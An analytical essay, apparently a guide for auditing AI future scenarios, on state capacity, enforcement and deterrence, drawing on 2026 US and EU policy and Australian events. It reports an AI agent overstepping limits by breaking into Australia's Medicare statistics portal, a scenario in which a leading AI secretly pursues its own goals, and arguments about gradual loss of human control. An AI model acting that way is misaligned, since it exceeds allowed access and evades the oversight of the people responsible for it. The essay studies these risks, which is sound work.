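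These figures imply that hardly any complicated programme should succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes.

One problem is that officials who fail to get an agreement usually try again. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, a second attempt brings the chance of getting each agreement to 99 percent. Allowing one retry per agreement raises the programme's chance of success from 0.06 percent to about 50 percent, and allowing a second raises it to about 93 percent.

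Officials also bundle agreements. If each of ten packages has a 90 percent chance of going through, the chance that all ten do is 35 percent. Bundling helps less if a package is harder to agree on than a single item. At 80 percent per package, the chance falls to 11 percent, which is still far above 0.06 percent.

Agreements also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the president strongly supports a programme. Each agreement has a 99 percent chance of success with that support and a 54 percent chance without it. Any single agreement still has a 90 percent chance overall, but the chance of getting all 70 is about 40 percent.

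Forecasters have a similar dispute about what some call the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* works backwards from the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75 percent chance. That implies something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and, given that, a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. People can be reluctant to give individual stages such high probabilities, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can always add another stage.

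Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* makes its forecast by multiplying such a series, and critics objected that many of the steps were correlated. Its authors replied that they had allowed for this. For example, they gave chip production a 46 percent chance given the earlier steps, and said their unconditional estimate would have been much lower. This answers the objection well, but a forecaster who uses conditional probabilities can still set them too low or overlook other routes to the same outcome.

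*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out the opposite error, that listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. Six independent routes with a 30 percent chance each give an 88 percent chance that at least one works. People also aren't always too pessimistic about chains of events. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in 1969 that people much preferred a gamble that needed four likely events to a gamble on one event with the same overall chance.

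Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation is most informative when every step is necessary, different people control the steps and there is no time to try again. For example, if seven legislatures must ratify a treaty by a fixed date and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all seven ratify is 48 percent.

The calculation also helps estimate delays. If officials keep trying until they have all 70 agreements, with a 90 percent chance of success per attempt, they should expect about eight refusals. If they seek the agreements one after another and each refusal causes a month's delay, the programme finishes about eight months late. Oakland could have tolerated that delay. In the six-sentence story, the legislature can be at most nine months late if it is to act before the company finishes its successor.

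### What climate modellers found

Climate researchers have added limits on state capacity to their scenarios and measured how the results change. The scenarios that dominate IPCC assessments are designed to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, typically with the same carbon price everywhere. Using a uniform price assumes that every government could enforce it.

Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, dropped that assumption. They designed 20 scenarios for eight computer models that link the economy, energy use and emissions. They based the institutional limits on the World Bank's government effectiveness score, which rates how well a government makes and carries out policy. Regions with lower scores had lower caps on their carbon prices and, in the main version, on how fast they could cut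 emissions. The scores improved over time in line with projected income, education and gender equality.

Without these limits, the most ambitious scenarios had about a 50 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. With them, the chance fell to between 5 and 45 percent, depending on the model and the other assumptions. Bertram and colleagues conclude that institutions were the most important constraint they studied, ahead of technology.

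They also fixed total global carbon dioxide emissions and checked how high carbon prices had to rise. Limits on technology alone changed the price by less than a factor of two in most models. Institutional limits alone made it two to three times as high in the most capable countries, which had to cut more because others could cut less. With both limits, it was three to four times as high. A scenario that understates several constraints at once may therefore be much more optimistic than it looks.

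In a harsher version, Bertram and colleagues kept every government at its 2020 score. When they also made pessimistic assumptions about technology and energy demand, the chance of staying below 2 °C was only about 30 to 50 percent. An auditor can copy this test without a computer model by retelling a scenario with each government's capacity fixed at its present level. If the ending changes, the original ending depends on governments getting better at the task.

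These numbers should be read with caution. The range from 5 to 45 percent is wide, and Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that it partly reflects how they chose to link government effectiveness to emission cuts. The World Bank score is general, so it may misjudge a country that is unusually good or bad at climate policy. Earlier judgements of feasibility have also been wrong. Prominent modelling work had concluded that staying below 2 °C would require every country to participate fully from 2010. That did not happen, but clean technology improved faster than the modellers expected, and the target remained feasible.

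### What the United States did in 2026

In June 2026, the US government made a leading AI company withdraw its best models, ten days after the president signed an order that made cooperation voluntary. The order of 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", told federal agencies to strengthen their own cybersecurity and set up a voluntary process for the developers of the most advanced models, according to Duque (2026) in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the order, the review before release would last 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

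The order did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would immediately have blocked any attempt.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision was apparently triggered by a message from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It describes the decision as arbitrary, made without a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Both models returned on 1 July.

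Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The article calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and describes it as a licensing system in practice.

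The table sets the withdrawal beside a harder task, halting a training run before it produces a model.

| Question | Withdrawing Anthropic's models | Halting a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Which body acts? | The Commerce Department | Whichever body learns of the run and has power over it |
| Under what law? | Export controls | A law that reaches work inside the country before there is a product |
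| With what staff? | Probably a few officials | People who can find the run and judge how dangerous it is |
| How fast? | Three days after the launch | Before the run ends |
| What is the nearest precedent? | Tests before release, which companies agreed to | The withdrawal of June 2026, in part |

The episode is good evidence that the US government can act within days against a large American company whose product is on sale to the public. It is also evidence that officials may find a legal basis in a law Congress wrote for another purpose, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a government without an AI statute is powerless.

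It is much weaker evidence that the government can find out for itself what a model can do. The warning apparently came from another company. The government did have some expertise, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models before release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had made models available for such tests since 2024. But those tests depended on the companies' cooperation, and if Transformer is right, the June decision wasn't based on them.

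A permanent system would need more than the power to stop a release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a threshold based on computing power is only a screen, because developers can stay below it or make a model more capable after the main training run. Regulators would also need to test for dangerous abilities, detect later changes to models, collect incident reports and update their criteria. Most of this work takes judgement, and much of it has to continue for years. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what staff or procedures the government has for it, and an auditor should record this capacity as unknown.

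The events of June also show why an audit needs to list a government's will and its capacity separately. Transformer notes that the administration had long opposed licensing AI. A scenario written in May 2026 could reasonably have assumed that the administration would not block a model, and would have been wrong within weeks. Officials changed their minds much faster than any government could have trained a corps of inspectors.

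The models were unavailable for 19 days. In the six-sentence story, the ban has to hold for at least a year while the company fights it in court. The American case makes the first days of that ban more believable but provides almost no evidence about the remaining months.

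## Whether institutions are assumed to stand still

Bertram and colleagues deliberately kept government effectiveness fixed at its 2020 level as a test. An AI scenario can include the same assumption by accident. In such a scenario, AI might transform medicine, war and office work within ten years while the tax system, courts and regulators stay the same.

Authors may deliberately hold an institution fixed, assume that institutions adapt as slowly as they did to earlier technologies, or assume that AI itself changes them, for better or worse. An auditor needs to know which assumption an author has made, because each can mislead readers differently.

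### Institutions frozen by design

The Government Office for Science built *AI Scenarios 2030* around six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have the best models, how secure AI systems are against malfunction and misuse, how widely people adopt them, how many workers they displace, and how far countries cooperate. Each of the five scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale covers plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means that AI is well ahead of what existed when the scenarios came out in June 2026.

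| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and organisations restrict what AI systems may do. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but anyone can download models almost as good as the best ones, and criminals use them heavily. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Companies in Augmented Growth keep people involved, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace workers, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every kind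 of mental work, and the leading system secretly pursues its own goals.

The scenarios leave out any policy response by the British government, which makes them more useful for testing policies. A department that wants to know whether a retraining scheme would help in the Transformation Economy scenario needs a version without the scheme for comparison.

The Government Office for Science warns that the scenarios are not predictions, and they exclude significant government intervention. As forecasts, they would give a strange picture of British politics. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, income tax revenue falls, crowds protest against AI, and AI has become the decisive political issue, yet the government does nothing about it. The Government Office for Science also admits that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly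 if it led to significant government intervention.

A forecaster using scenarios that assume the government does nothing has to adjust for how it might respond. For illustration, suppose the chance of recession-level unemployment by 2030 is 30 percent if the government does nothing, and acting in time would cut that to 18 percent. If the government has a 50 percent chance of acting in time, the overall chance is 24 percent. The adjustment could also raise the estimate, since a government might make things worse by rushing AI into services that aren't ready for it.

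The freeze is also incomplete. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United Kingdom, agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, so the British government has apparently negotiated and signed an agreement. AI has also made citizens' healthcare much better. Most British healthcare is public, so someone in government would have had to buy the systems. A department testing a policy on AI standards or health technology should check whether the scenario already includes part of that policy.

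The Government Office for Science concludes that outcomes depend on "governance, incentives and institutional capacity", but none of its six main uncertainties is about how well governments work at home. The Department of Health and Social Care partly filled this gap when it adapted three of the scenarios for its own planning. It redefined the security uncertainty as whether governance frameworks could manage risk without making the country less competitive.

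### Institutions that adapt at their usual pace

The best-known argument that institutions will have time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They offer this view both as a prediction and as advice on how to treat AI.

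Their argument starts with a chain of events in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Harms and benefits arise mostly once people use AI, so a sudden jump in what AI can do need not cause a sudden change in society.

The next premise is that safety rules slow adoption wherever mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the supervision of medical devices in the United States and the EU's AI Act. They had also collected about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. This is decent evidence about the past, but using it to predict the future assumes that the regulators stay in place. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the US government has been cutting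 expert staff and making career officials easier to dismiss. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A safety rule can therefore weaken for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI.

Outside the dangerous uses, the argument relies on organisations being slow to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged buildings and work around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By late 2025, the Government Office for Science reports, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, four times as many as in mid-2024. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that such figures are of little use without data on how long people use AI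 and for what. They are right about the measurement, but their point also means that the 2024 figure for working hours is no guide to later years.

Competition could still push companies to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to stop this one industry at a time by making companies bear the cost of poor safety, as happened with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Their recent example is Cruise, which fell behind Waymo, its rival in self-driving cars, partly because it lost its licence. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators acted slowly, partly because it was hard to show which harms the feeds had caused. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether an AI product's harms are easy to trace, as with cars, or hard to trace, as with social media feeds. It doesn't cover military AI, so its conclusions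 don't carry over to a scenario about an arms race between states.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation is already too slow and that very fast adoption could leave regulators no time to intervene. As an example of this slowness, Caputo notes that the US government recently needed three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments. Meanwhile, the length of software tasks that leading AI models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This comparison shows only that AI capabilities can advance faster than rules change, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that adoption is what matters. But a regulator's success can't be taken for granted in a scenario that covers less time than it takes to revise one rule.

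A claim that institutions will adapt "eventually" needs a date. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes a view in which markets, standards and regulators catch up with AI as they did with earlier technologies. It suggests that AI is following this historical pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but probably isn't if they are overwhelmed within months. This could serve as a signpost once someone specifies what counts as adapting, for example how many displaced workers have found new jobs after two years.

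### What the authors have said since

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, or vice versa. They think that people change their habits slowly but predictably, and that reform of "sclerotic institutions" is much less certain. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

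The separation matters because slow institutions support one argument and weaken the other. Doctors have time to adjust if hospitals take years to adopt AI, but attackers have time to break in if hospitals take years to strengthen their computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They propose resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which requires new laws, money, warning systems and cooperation between agencies. They also say that decades of accumulated procedures and veto points have "hobbled" the American state's capacity, and that its record on resilience so far is underwhelming.

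The safety argument depends on governments getting better at something its authors think the American government does badly. The argument is consistent, because they recommend this improvement, but a forecaster who borrows their conclusion that society can manage the risks has to estimate how likely the improvement is.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more explicit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they say that adapting to advanced AI will take dramatic institutional change. They criticise both people who treat existing organisations as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. For example, one person may assume that AI will cure most diseases quickly, and another that clinical trials will always take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster, a question that many scenarios of both kinds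 skip.

### Institutions that no longer need people

AI could also change what institutions are for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human labour and thinking, and until now a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. In the United States, wages account for about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending for about 70 percent.

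If AI does most work better and more cheaply, the state depends less on its citizens for revenue. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's wages and spending. A general strike that halves those payments costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If AI companies later provide 90 percent of the revenue, and wages and spending the other 10 percent, the same strike costs only 5 percent. Strikers then have much less power, even though the law on strikes hasn't changed.

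Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control even if nobody plans it or seizes power and each AI system does what its designers intended. In their scenario, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. The winners use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow further. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen during an economic boom, so that people grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

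The argument depends on some institutions not changing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while using AI systems involves few equivalent costs, which gives companies a reason to replace people. Legislatures could respond by taxing AI work or giving citizens a share of the profits, so the scenario depends on them not doing so, or doing too little. Kulveit and colleagues partly state this assumption when they write that households will lose purchasing power "without unprecedented changes in redistribution".

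Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop AI from replacing them even if they noticed it happening, because each defence depends on the others. Voters might use the state to protect their economic power, but the companies that gain from replacing them would use their own growing power to influence the same state. Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the objection that new technology has usually made people better off. They argue that earlier machines still needed people to work with them, so history offers no example of an economy that could do without people. This weakens the historical comparison but doesn't show that the outcome will be bad.

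Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Heountered by history, technological upheavals have usually provoked organised resistance, and people may react to AI long before it can do what they fear. This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and explain why they expect it to fail, but Jedlička is right that its failure is a strong assumption. In the Slow Burn scenario of *AI Scenarios 2030*, public opposition deters some organisations from using AI, while in Transformation Economy adoption stays at the maximum score despite large protests and populist campaigns. An author who includes protests should explain whether they reduce adoption, and why.

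Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it first appears. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that keep AI under close human control will be at a competitive disadvantage, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the disadvantage falls on companies that don't, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every decision is too slow to survive competition, and they propose audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns instead. The main question is whether these lighter controls still give people real influence once AI systems rarely make mistakes that customers notice, since a company could then have a commercial reason to prevent errors but none to keep people in charge.

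### Could AI make governments more capable?

Much of the work that limits a government's capacity is reading, checking and writing, which AI does well. Caputo argues that expert agencies need specialists to regulate complicated technologies, but that courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the agencies do. In response, American law required more records and explanations, which over time made government slower and even harder to follow.

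An agency could use AI to process claims and public comments, while a court or a congressional committee could use it to search the agency's records and identify the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo thinks existing systems could do the basic work, given careful testing and legal safeguards. Agencies would have to document each system they use, go through a new process when changing a model effectively changes a rule, and show judges that they had audited the system properly.

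This is a proposal, and there is little evidence yet that AI is making governments more capable. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, but a count of uses doesn't show whether the agencies make better decisions. Governments can also adopt AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the more ambitious idea that artificial general intelligence promises a bureaucracy without people.

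A large gain in state capacity would not by itself resolve the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raise. A state could use AI to collect taxes and enforce laws very well while needing its citizens less and less. In Mann's terms, its infrastructural power would grow, and its rulers might also gain despotic power because they no longer had to bargain with anyone. Caputo's proposal is relevant to this worry mainly because it gives AI to the people who oversee the government as well as to the government. Where a scenario has AI strengthen the state, an auditor should check whether courts, legislators and journalists have comparable tools.

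### The equal-access test

Many scenarios have AI transform companies and criminals while everyone who might restrain them works as before. To check for this, an auditor can list everything AI does for firms and attackers and ask, for each item, why governments and defenders don't get the same. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a question of this kind about *AI 2027*.

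The table applies the test to some events that often appear in AI stories.

| What AI does in the story | Who benefits | Who could use the same ability | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws in software | Criminals | Software companies and hospitals | Fixes take months to install |
| Does years of research in weeks | The leading AI company | Government testers and safety researchers | The company keeps its best model to itself |
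| Drafts legal arguments | A company fighting a ban | The regulator's lawyers | The regulator can't buy the system in time |
| Writes persuasive messages | A political campaign | Its opponents and election officials | Perhaps no reason |

An unequal result in a scenario isn't necessarily a mistake. In Take-Off, the US government reserves the most advanced systems for itself and a few companies, gives its Five Eyes allies limited access several months later, and releases the systems to the public later still. Readers may doubt that the government could keep this advantage, but they can see why others fall behind.

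Open Frontier does less well. Its attackers outpace its defenders because criminals can download powerful models and remove their safeguards, but defenders can download the same models. In Slow Burn, where AI has the same capability score, AI finds and fixes weaknesses more effectively and companies produce new software with far fewer security bugs. The Government Office for Science doesn't explain why Open Frontier lacks these improvements. There may be a good reason, such as small companies lacking the staff to use the models, and stating it would let readers judge an assumption that is now hidden.

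Defenders need to be able to install fixes quickly, as well as have access to a model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be at real risk. Suppose attackers and a software company start using a new model on the same day. The attackers exploit a flaw immediately, the company publishes a fix after two weeks, and a hospital takes another 12 weeks to install it, so the hospital is exposed for 14 weeks. Giving the company the model four weeks early would cut this to 10 weeks. If the hospital could install the fix in two weeks, the exposure would fall to four weeks even without the head start.

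The test can also change the staffing estimates from the previous section. The invented regulator needed 80 inspectors to visit 40 data centres a month, and took until December to hire them. If AI halved the work per inspection, the regulator would need only 40 inspectors and would have them in August. Halving the work may be optimistic, because someone would still have to visit the buildings. But an auditor who ignores the regulator's possible use of AI makes the same mistake as a scenario author who assumes that only the companies use it.

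Even with equal access to AI, the two sides may not end up where they started. The inspected companies could use AI to produce longer reports and more legal challenges, leaving the regulator with as much work as before. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar in legal services, where competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race that brings society little benefit. So when a scenario uses AI to make a regulator more effective, the auditor should also ask what companies could do with it.

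## Enforcement: whether rules are assumed to change behaviour

Better tools for a regulator matter only if companies then behave differently, and many scenarios leave that step out. For example, a scenario might read, "Parliament orders AI developers to report dangerous incidents within three days, and from then on the government knows what is going wrong." The order gives the government that knowledge only if developers notice their own incidents and would rather report them than keep quiet.

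Enforcement means the steps that turn a rule into behaviour. Someone detects a breach, works out who is responsible, decides the case and imposes a penalty. A scenario doesn't need to show all of this, because a company that expects to be caught may never break the rule. But the author should have some reason to assume the company expects this, such as earlier cases that ended in a penalty.

### Four steps, and who takes them

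The first to notice a breach may be an employee, a competitor, a victim or the company itself, rather than an inspector. In June 2026, the US government apparently learned about the weakness in Anthropic's model from Amazon. Detection fails when nobody looks, or when the people looking would rather find nothing, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat whom the factories chose and paid.

Investigators then have to work out who was responsible for the breach. If a criminal downloads a model and uses it to hack a hospital, the hospital may find out which model was used but not who was running it. Even a company's own model can cause trouble that nobody at the company intended, and the law may require some fault before the company can be penalized. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task)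 only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

A regulator or court decides the case. Under the same article, the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A scenario has to leave time for these protections and assign the case to the right office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office handles general-purpose models, while national authorities handle other AI systems. A company that builds a model and also sells a hiring tool based on it may have to deal with both.

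The penalty can fail because it is too small, because the company has no assets in the country to seize, or because it comes too late. A fine two years after a dangerous training run can discourage the next company but can't undo the run.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

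OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI had taken 83 days to tell the government, and the news took another nine days, 92 in total, to reach the prime minister's office.

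The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying much the same. The government's own inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, was more concerned with how the government found out. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit a novel incident like this one.

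The most useful finding for an auditor is that developers have the best view of what their models do, so the first two steps of enforcement may depend on the company under investigation. OpenAI came forward even though Australia had not yet made such reports compulsory, so it would be wrong to assume that companies always hide their mistakes. But a delay of 83 days would have been too long in the earlier example of a 100-day training run, because officials who learned of the run on day 83 would have issued their order on day 104. The six-sentence story would hold even with the same delay, since its legislature would still act about six months before the company finished the successor.

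The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans to make reporting compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) mentions "significant penalties", and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says the new laws would start in 2027. The government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they only ask officials to consider a reporting duty and give no start date. A scenario set in early 2027 therefore shouldn't assume that the duty exists.

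### When a penalty deters

A rule deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

The chance that a breach is punished depends on every step of enforcement. Suppose regulators detect half of all breaches, attribute 80 percent of those they detect, and find against the company in half of the cases they attribute. If the courts then uphold half of the penalties, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

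The European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected fine is at most €60 million, which deters only breaches worth less than that. If skipping a safety test would bring in €200 million by getting a model to customers sooner, the chance of punishment would have to be above one in three to deter it. If the gain is over €600 million, the fine would not deter the breach even if punishment were certain.

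Those figures assume the maximum fine, but the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A company that expects a quarter of the maximum would be deterred only from breaches worth less than €15 million.

The previous year's turnover is also a poor basis for fines in a scenario about transformative AI. If a company's turnover triples in a year, the maximum fine is only 1 percent of its current turnover. A company that believes it is about to build the first superintelligence may expect to earn more than all its past turnover combined, and a percentage of last year's turnover will not deter it. If such a company obeys a rule in a scenario, the author needs another explanation, such as officials who can shut down its data centres.

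A scenario also assumes when each rule takes effect. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site, reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, allowing it to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines. New transparency duties for some AI systems began on the same day. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026. But legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to the vendor Enterprise DNA. The powers over general-purpose models are four months old, so nobody can yet estimate from experience how often a breach leads to a fine.

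The same arithmetic applies to the reporting duty in the invented example. Suppose a developer has caused an incident that would cost it €600 million if the regulator found out. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, keeping quiet has an expected cost of €60 million, while reporting the incident and paying in full costs €600 million. To make silence equally expensive, the regulator would need an extra €5.4 billion fine for concealment, since 10 percent of €6 billion is €600 million. Cutting the fine below €60 million for companies that come forward would be much easier. A scenario that introduces heavy penalties and compulsory reporting together, and then has companies report everything, assumes that someone has set the penalties so that reporting costs less than silence.

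### What the fine leaves out

Companies worry about more than fines. Adding the other losses to the calculation partly answers this objection.

A breach can damage a company's reputation without a court ruling. In the example above, regulators detect and attribute 40 percent of breaches. If each of these becomes public and costs the company €200 million in lost business, the expected loss is €80 million, more than the €60 million expected from the fine. Together, the two losses deter breaches worth up to €140 million. But customers might not leave, especially if the company has the best model and they need it for their work.

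Losing access to a market can cost even more. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, wherever the provider is based. If exclusion would cost a company €2 billion in profit and is also 10 percent likely, it adds €200 million to the expected penalty. However, European hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would lose it too, so the company may doubt that the Commission would restrict it. The American withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gives companies some reason to take such threats seriously, though it lasted only 19 days.

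Voluntary compliance is hard to predict from fines alone. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had let the US government test their models since 2024, though no law required it. Companies may comply because they think a rule is right, want their competitors to follow it too, or fear that their staff would otherwise resign. An auditor should compare what companies give up to comply in the story with what companies have given up voluntarily before. Letting officials test a model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on its successor for 21 months, as the company does in the six-sentence story.

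### Finding out and acting on it

Verification means learning whether someone has broken a rule, so it covers detection and attribution. Acting on that knowledge requires a decision and a penalty, and people often use "enforcement" for this part alone. A scenario can include excellent verification but nobody to act on its findings, similar to the gap in decision procedures that a critic found in *AI 2040*.

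The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it is unusually specific. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, though Scher and colleagues say the political will for one doesn't exist yet. Whether rivals would join is a question about coordination, while enforcement concerns what would happen after they joined.

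The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval. Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

| Situation | What the draft provides | What it assumes |
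|---|---|---|
| A training run at a declared facility | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing if it is above the lower limit | Both countries have enough people who understand training code, and let each other's inspectors in |
| A suspected secret facility | Inspectors get access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country, if the Executive Council agrees | Intelligence agencies know roughly where to look |
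| A researcher does banned research | The researcher's own government imposes a penalty strong enough to deter others | Governments will punish people they may regard as a national asset |
| A member state breaks the rules | The Council can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions | The Council can agree that there was a breach |
| A state refuses to join, or leaves | Members withhold chips and can impose sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Some member is willing to carry out the threat |

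The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before it acts. At a declared facility, this requirement favours caution, because either country's inspectors can stop a training run. At a suspected secret facility, it favours the suspect, because either country could veto an inspection on its own territory or block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

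Scher and colleagues do allow for some of this. Each of the two countries keeps its own intelligence operation, and a veto by one would presumably make the other more suspicious. Any member with credible evidence may also act alone in an emergency. But enforcement between the two strongest members then depends mostly on what each is prepared to do to the other. The treaty would give them better information and an agreed definition of a breach, but no judge to decide whether one had occurred.

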